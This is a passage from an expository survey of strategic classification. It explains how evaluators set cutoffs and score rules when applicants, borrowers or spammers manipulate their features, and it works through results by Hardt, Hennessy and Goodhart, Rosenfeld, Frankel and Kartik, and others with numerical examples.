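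Separability is also a strong assumption about costs. It implies that a family can sell 50 books, spend the money on a certificate and pay nothing overall. In practice, changing one feature rarely offsets the full cost of changing another.

### Learning the threshold from examples

The Jury usually knows the true labels of only a sample of people. Hardt and colleagues assume that it has m examples with true features and labels, and that it knows the cost function. Their algorithm has three steps:

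1. For each person in the sample, take the price tag and add 2. This is the highest cutoff that the person would pay to reach, and it becomes a candidate. If no features have that price tag, use the highest one available below it. Add one more candidate that rejects everyone.
2. For each candidate s, count the people in the sample whom it would put on the wrong side, given that everyone with a price tag above s − 2 will get in.
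3. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

A cutoff between two neighbouring candidates admits the same members of the sample as one of them, so m + 1 candidates are enough.

Suppose the Jury doesn't know that the true cutoff on the 0-to-10 scale is 6. It has records of three unqualified applicants, at 2.1, 3.8 and 5.5, and three qualified ones, at 6.4, 7.2 and 9.0. The candidate cutoffs are 4.1, 5.8, 7.5, 8.4, 9.2 and 10, the top of the scale, plus one that rejects everyone. A cutoff of 7.5 lets in the applicant at 5.5, and one of 9.2 shuts out the applicant at 6.4. A cutoff of 8.4 makes no errors on the sample, so the Jury publishes it. The algorithm counts applicants who would exactly break even as getting in, and the proof assumes there are no such ties. In the full population, this cutoff wrongly shuts out applicants between 6 and 6.4, who make up 4% of the total. A larger sample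 would probably include qualified applicants closer to 6 and bring the cutoff closer to 8.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the published rule's accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum if

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

The condition doesn't include the number of features or the complexity of the true label. This is surprising because complicated targets normally take more data or computing time to learn, and some are intractable. The Jury avoids this difficulty because it never tries to learn the target in full, and manipulation would erase the finer distinctions anyway.

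With 95% confidence, the condition requires about 395,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum and about 1.75 million to come within 5 points. These numbers suffice in the worst case, and finding a single cutoff usually takes far fewer.

A second version of the guarantee covers evaluators that reuse their data. A school might use the same records first to predict grades and later to recruit for its basketball team. The sample then has to work for every target in some class at once, so Hardt and colleagues add the Rademacher complexity of the class to the left-hand side of the condition. Rademacher complexity measures how well the targets in the class can match random labels. The algorithm still runs quickly, even if the targets are computationally hard to learn.

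### When there is no common way in

The price-tag argument fails when the lowest-cost accepted point differs from person to person. Suppose the cost is a metric, which means it behaves like distance on a map. It is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Applicants then go to the nearest accepted point, and applicants in different places can have different nearest points.

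If the Jury accepts a point, everyone within a distance of 2 can get accepted by moving there. This group may include both qualified and unqualified people, and whether the point is worth accepting depends on which other points the Jury accepts. With n points, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of accepted points.

Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal combination is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns each logic puzzle into a population in which any two points are either 1.5 apart, close enough to be worth moving between, or 2.5 apart, which is too far. The Jury can do better than rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem remains hard even if the Jury knows every true label.

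A Jury might settle for a classifier that it can't improve by changing its decision on any single point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that under metric costs, finding even such a classifier is as hard as a class of local search problems with no known efficient method.

Both results are about the worst case. Hardt and colleagues' theorem also uses a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, for example, 5 percentage points. Their partial solution applies when applicants have k separable ways to manipulate and use the one with the lowest cost. The Jury can then set one threshold for each way and require applicants to meet them all. Any cost function on a finite population can take this form if k is large enough, but the running time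 grows as mᵏ, where m is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and three ways to manipulate, the Jury has to check about a billion combinations of thresholds.

Manipulation can also make a problem impossible to learn from any amount of data. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct such a case in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, using a line where everyone can move up to a fixed distance. In a simplified version, each rule accepts isolated points just above some of the whole numbers, and no two rules share a point. If nobody moves, one accepted applicant is enough to identify the rule. If applicants can move up to a third of a unit, someone at 1.33 can reach an accepted point under every rule that accepts a point near 1. The same is true of applicants at 2.33, 3.33 and so on. Every pattern of acceptances among these applicants is possible, so the results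 for some of them don't help predict the rest.

These rules are contrived. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both the rules and the possible moves can be written as formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear classifiers, decision trees and most distances used in practice.

### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users recommend places. They used 15 of the 60 available features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

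A spammer's main cost is lost revenue, since a message without its link no longer serves its purpose. Hardt and colleagues therefore set a cost of 1 for reducing the number of links, phone numbers, email addresses or any of four other features by one standard deviation. Raising the number of followers or any of three other features also cost 1. Raising the number of words, capital letters or either of two other features cost only 0.1.

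With linear costs like these, the classifier compares a weighted sum of the features to a cutoff, and the weights are the assumed costs. The data determine only the cutoff. An SVM instead learns its weights from the data, without using the costs.

Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. In one comparison, the assumed weights were about 23 degrees off the true ones, and the true cost also included a squared distance, which isn't separable. Their classifier was still more accurate than a linear SVM, even when spammers could manipulate only a little. A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights with the cost weights was more accurate over a wide range of settings, presumably because it also used information from the data about which features predict spam.

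Hardt and colleagues used real reviews but simulated the manipulation by calculating how each spammer would respond, and they call their cost values "rather arbitrary". The experiment is good evidence that the method can tolerate moderate errors in the costs, but it is no evidence that spammers respond as the model assumes. With the experiment's 7,076 examples and 95% confidence, the theoretical guarantee only puts the classifier within 63 percentage points of the strategic maximum, which is too loose to be useful for a yes-or-no decision.

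### Bunching just above an empty gap

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, every agent manipulates, wherever they start. Under a cutoff of 8 on the 0-to-10 scale, only the one-fifth of applicants who start between 6 and 8 do so. They all show exactly 8, a pile-up that economists call bunching, and nobody is left showing a score between 6 and 8. Within this band, applicants who start further from the cutoff manipulate more. An applicant at 6.1 moves by 1.9, while one at 7.9 moves by only 0.1.

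Bunching is a sign of manipulation but not necessarily of bad decisions. Everybody in the bunch is unqualified when the Jury posts a cutoff of 6, but qualified when it posts 8. The two bunches are the same size, and an evaluator can tell them apart only by finding out whether the people in them turn out to be qualified.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the model produces a jump in the distribution whenever agents respond at all. If costs differ between agents, this affects who moves, but those who move still go to the cutoff. If agents only approximately maximize their payoff, some overshoot the cutoff and the spike there spreads out, but none stop short of it, so there is still a gap below.

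Jagadeesan and colleagues point to real distributions that have neither a spike nor a gap. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores from that year is smooth at 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a few fake reviews can raise a restaurant's displayed rating by half a star if its average is near a rounding point. Researchers still found no significant jump at those points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers raised marks that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures in 2012.

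The teachers fit the model well because they knew the cutoff and could set a score exactly. Borrowers have much less control over a credit score, and lenders may use different cutoffs and consider other information. A smooth distribution is therefore weak evidence that nobody is manipulating, but stronger evidence against the assumption that agents hit the cutoff precisely. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, similarly notes that assuming a precise response makes the model easy to analyse but produces sharp jumps that often don't match real behaviour.

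Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest instead that agents aim for the cutoff with some random error, which smooths out the spike and fills the gap. This also lowers the best cutoff. They prove, under mild assumptions, that exact responses give the highest optimal cutoff of any model in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the cutoff falls. On the 0-to-10 scale, a cutoff of 8 is perfectly accurate only if every applicant between 6 and 8 reaches it. If some aim for 8 and land on 7.8, the Jury will reject people who were qualified from the start.

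## The shape of manipulation costs and the effect of misjudging them

Under a score rule, an agent manipulates until the marginal cost, the cost of the next unit, equals the rule's slope. Under a cutoff rule, moving part of the way gains the agent nothing, so the agent compares the total cost of reaching the cutoff with the value of being accepted. The same cost function can therefore cause no trouble under one rule and make the other useless.

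### Marginal cost and total cost

Suppose raising a feature costs 1 per unit, no matter how far the agent has already raised it. Under a score rule with a slope of 0.9, each unit earns 0.9 and costs 1, so nobody manipulates. With a slope of 1.1, every unit brings a net gain of 0.1, so agents raise the feature as far as they can. If the feature has a ceiling, they all reach it, and the feature no longer gives any information about them.

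*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) proves the same result for any number of features when the cost is proportional to the distance moved. If the slopes are small enough, agents stay where they are. Otherwise they have no best response, because a larger manipulation is always better.

The same linear cost is harmless under a cutoff rule. If acceptance is worth 2, nobody moves more than 2 units, so a Jury that knows this can raise its cutoff by 2.

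Hennessy and Goodhart rule out linear costs by requiring γ, the exponent in their cost function, to be above 1. Nearly linear costs still produce extreme behaviour. In their formula, an agent moves a feature by (p/c)^(1/(γ−1)), where p is the slope and c scales the cost. With γ = 2, an agent moves the feature by 0.5 if the slope is half of c and by 2 if it is twice c. With γ = 1.1, those distances become about 0.001 and 1,024.

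Manipulation also depends on the marginal reward. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that a higher prediction is worth the same to an agent wherever the agent starts. In Gamba and Hennessy's model of lending, borrowers with better scores get lower interest rates, but each further improvement lowers the rate by less. Suppose the lender recovers nothing after a default and only needs to break even, with a risk-free rate of zero. Raising the estimated chance of repayment from 50% to 60% then lowers the interest rate from 100% to 67%, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers the rate from 25% to 11%. Borrowers with weak scores therefore manipulate more, and we should no longer expect everyone to pad equally.

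Some manipulations come in only one size, such as hiring an adviser to restate the accounts. A borrower then compares total cost with total gain even under a score rule. Gamba and Hennessy find that this changes the slope the lender should publish. With quadratic costs, a lender who plans ahead chooses nearly the same rule as one who refits until the rule settles, but the two rules differ markedly when manipulation has a fixed size. The lender who plans ahead then flattens the slope if the feature predicts repayment weakly and steepens it if it does so strongly.

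### Absolute, relative and separable costs

The models use three families of cost functions. In the examples below, the cost functions are all quadratic in some sense, and acceptance under the cutoff rule is worth 2.

| Cost of raising a feature from x to y | Response to a score rule with slope p | Who moves under a cutoff rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute: c(y − x)²/2 | Everyone adds p/c | Agents within 2/√c of the cutoff |
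| Relative: c(y − x)²/(2x) | Everyone adds the same percentage | Agents within 2√(x/c) of the cutoff, so larger x can move further |
| Separable: y²/2 − x²/2 | Everyone below p moves up to exactly p | Agents for whom the difference is below 2 |

Separable costs behave very differently from the others under a score rule. A separable cost is the value assigned to the agent's final position minus the value assigned to its starting position, so the cost of the next unit depends only on where the agent is now. With a slope of 4, agents who start at 1 and at 3 both stop at exactly 4, as does everyone else who starts below 4, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Absolute costs preserve the gaps between agents, which is why Hennessy and Goodhart can correct for manipulation by lowering the intercept.

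Hennessy and Goodhart object that Hardt and colleagues consider only separable costs. Gamba and Hennessy add that this class includes linear costs but excludes quadratic costs and other standard measures of distance. They are right about quadratic costs, which are based on the square of the distance moved. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, and one moves to 2 and the other to 3. A separable cost is a value assigned to the destination minus a value assigned to the starting point, so the total cost is the same whichever agent goes to which destination. With squared distances, the total is 4 + 4 = 8 if the agent at 0 moves to 2 and the agent at 1 moves to 3, but 9 + 1 = 10 if they swap destinations.

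Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean (straight-line) distance isn't separable. But "only" is too strong, because their extension covers agents with several separable ways to manipulate. For a cost that behaves like distance, the number of ways needed depends on how many points it takes to cover the space to within a small margin. That number can be too large for the algorithm to handle, so the extension is a better answer to the objection in theory than in practice.

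### One feature and several

Excluding quadratic costs hardly matters for a cutoff rule on one feature. Suppose applicants are scored from 0 to 10, higher scores mean better applicants, and those scoring 6 or more are qualified. Applicants can move up to 2 units whether a move of a units has a linear cost of a or a quadratic cost of a²/2. The same people can therefore reach any given cutoff under either cost, and the best cutoff is 8 for both. A Jury facing quadratic costs could use Hardt and colleagues' algorithm with the linear cost and do just as well.

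An evaluator with a score rule cannot make this substitution. Agents with the quadratic cost add 0.5 at a slope of 0.5 and 2 at a slope of 2. Agents with the linear cost add nothing at a slope of 0.5 and have no reason to stop adding at a slope of 2.

With several features, the choice of cost function also matters for cutoff rules. Suppose a school sees a test score and the number of books at home, and pupils are qualified if their true test score is at least 6, however many books they have. Raising the test score by coaching costs 1 per unit, and adding books costs 0.5 per unit. If families pay for each change separately, the school can ignore the books and require a test score of 8, which admits exactly the qualified pupils.

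Now suppose the cost is separable and depends only on how much a family raises the sum of its test score and half its number of books. Families can then trade two books for one point of test score at no cost, so those with enough books can reach any test score, and a cutoff on the test score no longer identifies good pupils. The school can only set a cutoff on the sum, which admits some families because of their books. A school that wrongly assumes separable costs will classify less accurately than it could have.

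Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study costs that depend only on the distance moved. They allow many measures of distance and let the cost rise with distance in any way. If the rule compares a weighted sum of features to a cutoff, the most that manipulation can add to the sum is the same for every agent. This maximum is the furthest distance worth moving times the dual norm of the weights, a measure of their size. For Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector. With weights of 3 and 4, the length is 5, so agents who will move up to 2 units can add up to 10. The Jury can then keep its weights, raise the cutoff by 10, and admit the same people it would have admitted without manipulation.

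This correction is the counterpart of lowering the intercept in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. It is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' proof that distance-like costs make the problem NP-hard, because that proof allows any pattern of qualified and unqualified people, while the correction preserves only the decisions of a linear rule.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's dual norm also produces the penalties that Hennessy and Goodhart derived for regression. When agents can move each feature up to a fixed limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which Lasso restricts. When the cost depends on Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and Ridge restricts that sum. If some features are easier to change than others, the dual norm counts the weights on those features more heavily, which an ordinary penalty does not.

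### The spam data with the right and the wrong cost

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, measured how much assuming the wrong manipulation cost could hurt a classifier's accuracy. Using the same Brazilian spam data as Hardt and colleagues, they trained linear classifiers on unmanipulated features, simulated the users' responses, and tested the classifiers on the manipulated features. Random guessing would be right half the time. They averaged the results over several random splits of the data into parts of 60%, 20% and 20%.

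The simulated users' cost was (1 − γ) times Hardt and colleagues' linear cost plus γ times the squared distance. Here γ is a weight, not an exponent. Some squared distance was necessary because a purely linear cost lets users trade one feature for another, like the families who swapped books for coaching, and every user can then get accepted at zero cost unless the classifier's weights exactly match the cost weights.

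| Classifier | Features at the test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores manipulation | True | 81% |
| Ignores manipulation | Manipulated | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, assuming linear costs | Manipulated, γ near 0 | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, assuming linear costs | Manipulated, γ larger | falls quickly to 50% |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, using the true cost | Manipulated, γ of 0.2 or more | about 80% |

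Levanon and Rosenfeld's method imputes manipulation to the training data, as Hennessy and Goodhart's algorithm does for regression. Under a cutoff, a tiny change in the weights can make a person suddenly start manipulating, so standard training methods don't provide a useful direction for adjusting the weights. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the cutoff with a smooth curve during training.

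The comparison shows how much it helps to know the right cost, but the test users followed almost exactly the response model the method had trained on, so the result is not evidence that anyone could recover 80% against real spammers. The fall to 50% is hard to reconcile with Hardt and colleagues' finding that their algorithm still beat a standard classifier when the true cost included a squared distance. Both tests simulated the spammers, so neither shows how robust the algorithm is in practice.

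In another of their experiments, a classifier with a wrong model of manipulation was less accurate than one with no model at all. They generated points on a curve and let simulated agents move only along it. A classifier that ignored manipulation was right 89% of the time, while one that assumed agents could move freely in any direction was right only 52% of the time. A third classifier, which first estimated the curve from the data and then accounted for movement along it, was right 98% of the time.

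### A cost that is wrong by a factor of two

Hennessy and Goodhart's formulas also give the error when the evaluator is wrong about c. Suppose the clean model is 10 + 2x, costs are quadratic, and the evaluator believes that c = 4. It publishes 9 + 2x if it thinks costs are absolute and 10 + 1.46x if it thinks they are relative. For comparison, suppose a Jury posts a cutoff of 8 on the 0-to-10 scale because it believes that moving costs 1 per unit.

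| True cost | Absolute costs: error in every prediction | Relative costs: effective slope, which should be 2 | Cutoff of 8: share of wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of what the evaluator believes | 1 too high | 2.54 | 20% |
| As the evaluator believes | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Twice what the evaluator believes | 0.5 too low | 1.73 | 10% |

Overestimating the cost does more damage than underestimating it by the same factor, because the amount of manipulation depends on 1/c.

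The mistake is the same for everyone under absolute costs, so it doesn't change the ranking, but under relative costs it grows with the true feature. If c is really 2, an agent with a true feature of 3 gets 17.6 instead of 16, and an agent with a true feature of 10 gets 35.4 instead of 30. The ranking still stays the same with one feature. With several features, the evaluator may misjudge some costs more than others, in which case it gives some features too much weight and ranks agents wrongly.

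An evaluator can also fail to notice that no published slope would correct for manipulation. Suppose the feature is debt, with a clean slope of −0.75, and the evaluator publishes −1 because it believes c = 4. If c is really 2, applicants hide half their debts and the effective slope is only −0.5, which is the strongest that any published slope could achieve.

The exponent γ matters as much as c. Under absolute costs, halving c multiplies the bias by 2^(1/(γ−1)). The bias doubles when γ = 2, rises by about 7% when γ = 11 and increases by a factor of 1,024 when γ = 1.1. An evaluator can therefore rely on a rough guess at c if agents face something close to a hard limit on manipulation, but not if each further unit of manipulation costs about as much as the last.

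Under absolute costs, the evaluator can discover its mistake before it observes any outcomes. If c = 4, agents raise the feature by 0.5 in response to a slope of 2. If the average instead rises by 1, c must be 2, and the evaluator should lower the intercept by another point. This inference is valid only if the true features haven't changed on average, because applicants who actually saved more would look the same as applicants who padded more.

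### Learning from repeated responses

Dong and colleagues study a learner that never knows the costs or sees the true features of anyone who manipulates. In each round, the learner posts a linear rule and one agent arrives. The learner sees the features the agent chooses to show and then learns the agent's true label. Costs can differ between agents. Dong and colleagues assume that only agents with the undesirable label manipulate, because they don't want a spam filter that works only if honest senders also rewrite their emails. The learner's task is classification, but the agents' reward rises with the score, so the agents face a score rule.

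Because the learner can't calculate how a manipulator would have responded to a different rule, it makes small random changes to its weights and measures the resulting losses. When an honest agent arrives, the features are true, so the learner can compute directly how to improve the rule. Over many rounds, these adjustments bring the learner's average loss close to what the best fixed rule would have achieved, given how agents would have responded to that rule.

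This requires costs that grow more than proportionally with distance, such as squared distance. The learner's loss is then convex, so the search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best overall. Learning is slow when many agents manipulate. If a constant share of them do, the guaranteed limit on the gap from the best fixed rule shrinks with the fourth root of the number of agents, so halving it takes 16 times as many agents, compared with four times as many if nobody manipulates.

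### Committing once under uncertainty

Some evaluators can't experiment like this. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give financial regulation and school testing as examples, since repeated trials there may be too costly or unethical. Guarantees about long-run averages also don't rule out a disastrous round. They argue that assuming known responses "effectively takes the sting out of Goodhart's law", because much of the difficulty in practice comes from not knowing how people will respond. The criticism applies to Hennessy and Goodhart as much as to Hardt and colleagues.

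Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a small error in the costs can severely reduce a linear classifier's accuracy. For any two cost functions in their family that weight the features differently, however slightly, there is a population for which a perfect classifier exists under each cost, but a classifier that is perfect under one gets half its decisions wrong under the other. They construct this population specifically to exploit the error, so the result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that failures this bad are common.

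Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a more ordinary population, with two bell-shaped groups of equal size. Here a Jury that assumes the wrong cost chooses the right weights but puts the cutoff in the wrong place. Errors about the features that are easiest to manipulate matter most. If a feature costs 0.01 per unit to change instead of the expected 0.02, the error is tiny in absolute terms, but agents can move that feature twice as far. In their examples, these errors accumulate as the number of features grows, and the classifier's performance approaches guessing.

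They propose that the evaluator list every cost function it considers plausible, rather than rely on a single estimate, and choose the classifier whose worst error across the list is smallest. Levanon and Rosenfeld had tried a version of this on simulated data with two features and quadratic costs. The true cost was 0.5 but their estimate was 2, which implied that agents would move only half as far as they really could. A classifier built for the estimated cost was right 74% of the time, one built for costs from 0.3 to 3.7 was right 91% of the time, and one built for the true cost was right almost every time. This caution can also reduce accuracy if the list includes costs far from the true one, because the evaluator then guards against manipulation that won't happen.

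Costs may also depend on the evaluator's own past decisions, and *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* criticizes earlier work for treating them as fixed. For example, an estimate of c from the corset's first period would have been too high for the second, when British banks had more practice at getting around it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives manipulation and improvement separate costs and allows either to fail, so the evaluator also has to judge how likely each is to work.

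### Agents who misjudge the cutoff

Even an evaluator who knows the costs may misjudge how precisely agents respond to them. The spikes and gaps that Jagadeesan and colleagues criticize arise because the reward jumps at the cutoff. The reward has no such jump under a score rule, so this criticism doesn't apply to Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead put the randomness in what agents believe about the rule. Each agent misreads the cutoff by a random amount, then responds perfectly to the cutoff it sees. No agent's manipulation cost therefore exceeds the value of acceptance, whereas adding random errors to the agents' final features would push some agents' costs above that value.

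Suppose that on the 0-to-10 scale, a third of applicants read the cutoff correctly, a third read it half a unit too low and a third read it half a unit too high. Acceptance is still worth 2, and moving costs 1 per unit. If the Jury posts 8, applicants who read it as 7.5 and move there are rejected. Some applicants with a true 6.2 read it as 8.5 and don't move, although reaching 8 would have cost them less than acceptance is worth. The Jury gets 8.3% of its decisions wrong, all of them rejections of qualified people. The best cutoff is now 7.5, which lowers the error rate to 6.7% and means qualified applicants don't have to move as far.

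Random misreading also makes refitting more stable when some applicants never manipulate. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under their model of random misreading, there is a cutoff that no small adjustment would improve, judged on the data that cutoff produces. This holds whatever the share of applicants who never manipulate. In their simulations, the refitted cutoff also swung much less than it did with exact responses.

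They suggest that an evaluator could estimate the amount of misreading by asking a sample of people where they think the cutoff is, without first exposing anyone to a bad rule. But their guarantee requires a very accurate estimate. With one feature, if the estimated variance of the misreading is 1% too high, the guarantee allows the chosen cutoff's error rate to be up to 10 percentage points above the best possible, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

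Agents can misread score rules too. With c = 4 and a published slope of 2, an agent who reads the slope correctly adds 0.5, while one who thinks it is 2.4 adds 0.6. The responses remain smooth, but agents with the same costs now pad by different amounts, so an evaluator can't correct the predictions for all of them by lowering the intercept.

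## Differences between agents and the limits of correction

Lowering the intercept also fails when all agents read the rule correctly but some can manipulate more easily than others, for example when one website has a specialist in search rankings and another doesn't. Such differences can do far more damage than manipulation itself.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study agents who differ in their natural value of a feature, which they would show if nothing depended on it, and in their gaming ability, which determines how far they move the feature in response to a given rule. An evaluator wants to know the natural value but sees only the sum of that value and the change due to gaming. Frankel and Kartik prove that the evaluator should commit to giving the data less weight than would best predict the natural value once the agents have responded.

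### The same padding, spread unevenly

The numbers in this example match a case Frankel and Kartik solve. The outcome equals the true feature, which has a variance of 1, so an evaluator that predicts the average for everyone has a mean squared error of 1. Half the agents cannot manipulate. The other half have quadratic costs with c = 1/2, so raising the feature by an amount a costs a²/4. If the published slope is p, each extra unit earns p and has a marginal cost of a/2, so these agents stop at a = 2p. The two groups have the same average true feature.

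The clean slope is 1. If the evaluator keeps it, half the agents add 2 to the feature and the rest add nothing, for an average of 1. The evaluator lowers the intercept by 1, which makes the predictions right on average. But the prediction is still 1 too high for each manipulator and is now 1 too low for everyone else. The squared error is 1, so the evaluator would do just as well ignoring the feature.

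If everyone could manipulate and had c = 1, the average padding would be the same as in the mixed population, but lowering the intercept by 1 would make every prediction exactly right. Even if everyone had c = 1/2, which would double the average padding, the evaluator would lose no information.

In the mixed population, no useful rule can be manipulation-proof in Hennessy and Goodhart's sense. Two agents with the same true feature, only one of whom can manipulate, show values 2p apart, so their predictions differ by 2p². The predictions are equal only if p = 0, and then the rule doesn't use the feature.

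### Why the best slope is too flat for its own data

The evaluator can still do much better than an error of 1 by changing the slope. At a slope of p, manipulators add p more than the average and the others add p less. The rule multiplies these deviations by p, so they change each prediction by p² in one direction or the other, which contributes p⁴ to the squared error. The rule also gives each unit of the true feature a weight of p when it deserves 1, which contributes (1 − p)². If the intercept is right on average, the total error is

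(1 − p)² + p⁴

Suppose the evaluator refits the rule every year. If the published slope is p, the new least-squares slope is the covariance between the shown feature and the outcome, which is 1, divided by the variance of the shown feature, which is 1 + p². Starting from a published slope of 1, the next estimates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61. The slope settles where p = 1/(1 + p²), or p³ + p = 1, which gives about 0.68. The error at this Nash fixed point is 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32.

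An evaluator that commits in advance can minimize the error formula directly. The derivative is zero when 2p³ + p = 1, which gives a slope of about 0.59 and an error of 0.17 + 0.12 = 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik explain the difference by splitting the error another way. One part is information loss, the error that would remain even if the evaluator fitted the best line to the data its rule produces. The other is the extra error from publishing a different line.

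| Published slope | Information loss | Extra error from not using the best-fitting line | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the fixed point, the extra error is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in the slope hardly raises it. Information loss is not at a minimum there, so lowering the slope by 0.01 reduces it by about 0.006 and adds only about 0.0004 of extra error. This argument covers only small changes, but Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed slope overall in their model, which allows only linear rules, is always positive and below every positive fixed point.

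Refitting the old slope reduces the error much more than moving from refitting to commitment does. In the example, refitting cuts the error from 1 to 0.32, and commitment cuts it only slightly further, to 0.29. When gaming ability is unrelated to the true feature, the best committed slope is at most about 21% below the fixed point, however much agents differ.

Commitment also requires market power. When the slope is set at 0.59, a slope of 0.74 would fit the resulting data better, and a competitor could use that steeper slope without changing how agents behave. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that a dominant search engine could underuse its data, but that a bank with many competitors would be at a disadvantage if it did. They expect a competitive market to reach the fixed point, which a government might be able to improve on.

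### When gaming ability is related to the outcome

Differences in gaming ability do less harm if they are related to what the evaluator wants to know. Frankel and Kartik give the example of school tests, where pupils from richer homes tend to be better prepared for college and to have more help studying to the test. Score gains from studying to the test are then partly a sign of preparation, and the evaluator loses less information than if gaming ability and preparation were unrelated.

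The relationship may also be reversed, as when the online sellers who buy fake reviews are the same ones who cut corners on their products. Suppose that at a slope of p, each extra point of true quality goes with p/4 less padding. At a slope of 2, the gaps between sellers' ratings are then half the gaps in their true quality, and multiplying by 2 restores them, so the predictions are perfect. If padding responds slightly more strongly than this, a slope near 2 still works almost perfectly, but refitting no longer settles there. The only fixed point is near 4, where all sellers show almost the same rating, which makes the feature nearly useless. This is a limiting case, in which padding depends almost entirely on quality, but it shows that commitment can help far more than in the first example.

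An evaluator may even want to reward gaming ability, for example because pupils who are good at preparing for tests may also do well in college courses. If gaming ability has enough weight in what the evaluator wants to predict, the evaluator should publish a slope steeper than the fixed point, because stronger incentives make differences in gaming ability more visible. With the costs in the first example, that weight must be above about 38%.

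A measure can lose information even when agents are equally able to game it. Frankel and Kartik note that if a test has a maximum score, pupils with identical costs can bunch at that score. Separable costs had a similar effect under a score rule, because agents with different true features all moved to the same point.

### Choosing whom to wrong at a cutoff

An evaluator who uses a cutoff rule may have no correction comparable to the flatter slope. Suppose again that applicants' true features are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that those at 6 or above are qualified. When everyone could move up 2 units, a cutoff of 8 classified all applicants correctly. Now suppose that half can move up 2 units and half cannot move at all, and that the ability to move is unrelated to an applicant's true features.

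If the cutoff is 7, applicants who can move get in if they start at 5 or above, including unqualified ones between 5 and 6. Applicants who cannot move get in only if they start at 7 or above, so the rule rejects qualified ones between 6 and 7. Each of these two misclassified groups makes up 5% of all applicants.

| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants admitted | Qualified applicants rejected | Total error |
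| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Every cutoff from 6 to 8 gives the same 10% error. Raising the cutoff within this range keeps out more unqualified applicants who can manipulate, but it rejects an equal number of additional qualified applicants who cannot. More data would help the evaluator find this range but could not reduce the error below 10%.

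The evaluator would also be tempted to change its cutoff after posting 8. It would find that it had rejected qualified applicants between 6 and 8, while all the manipulators were at exactly 8 and qualified. It would then lower the cutoff to 6, and the next year unqualified applicants would move up to 6.

The error depends on how much farther one group can move than the other, not on how far either can move. If one half could move 3 units and the other half 2, the best cutoffs would run from 8 to 9 and the error would be only 5%, even though applicants would manipulate more.

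*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves a general version of this result. It considers two groups, and any given manipulation costs one of them at least as much as the other. The costs may differ because prices differ or because the same expense is a greater sacrifice for poorer people. The evaluator knows both groups' costs but has to publish one rule for everybody, since it can rarely use group membership openly, especially when the law protects the characteristic.

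Each group has a cutoff that would classify its members perfectly, and the low-cost group's cutoff is at least as high as the high-cost group's. Hu and colleagues show that an evaluator minimizing errors will choose a cutoff between the two, whatever relative weight it gives to the two kinds of error. The evaluator may then admit unqualified members of the low-cost group and reject qualified members of the high-cost group, but it will not make the opposite error in either group. They prove that the same pattern holds for several features when costs are linear. The evaluator therefore cannot match the accuracy that Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can achieve when everyone shares a cost function, even if each group's costs are separable.

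The tie between cutoffs in the example depends on its simple numbers. Even with equal groups spread evenly over the scale, equal penalties for the two errors and costs in a fixed proportion, Hu and colleagues find a tie only when costs are linear. If each further unit costs more towards the top of the scale, neither group can move as far to reach a high cutoff, and the gap between the distances they can move is smaller. The evaluator then chooses the strictest cutoff in the range, and the only errors are rejections of qualified people in the high-cost group. If each further unit costs less, the evaluator chooses the most lenient cutoff.

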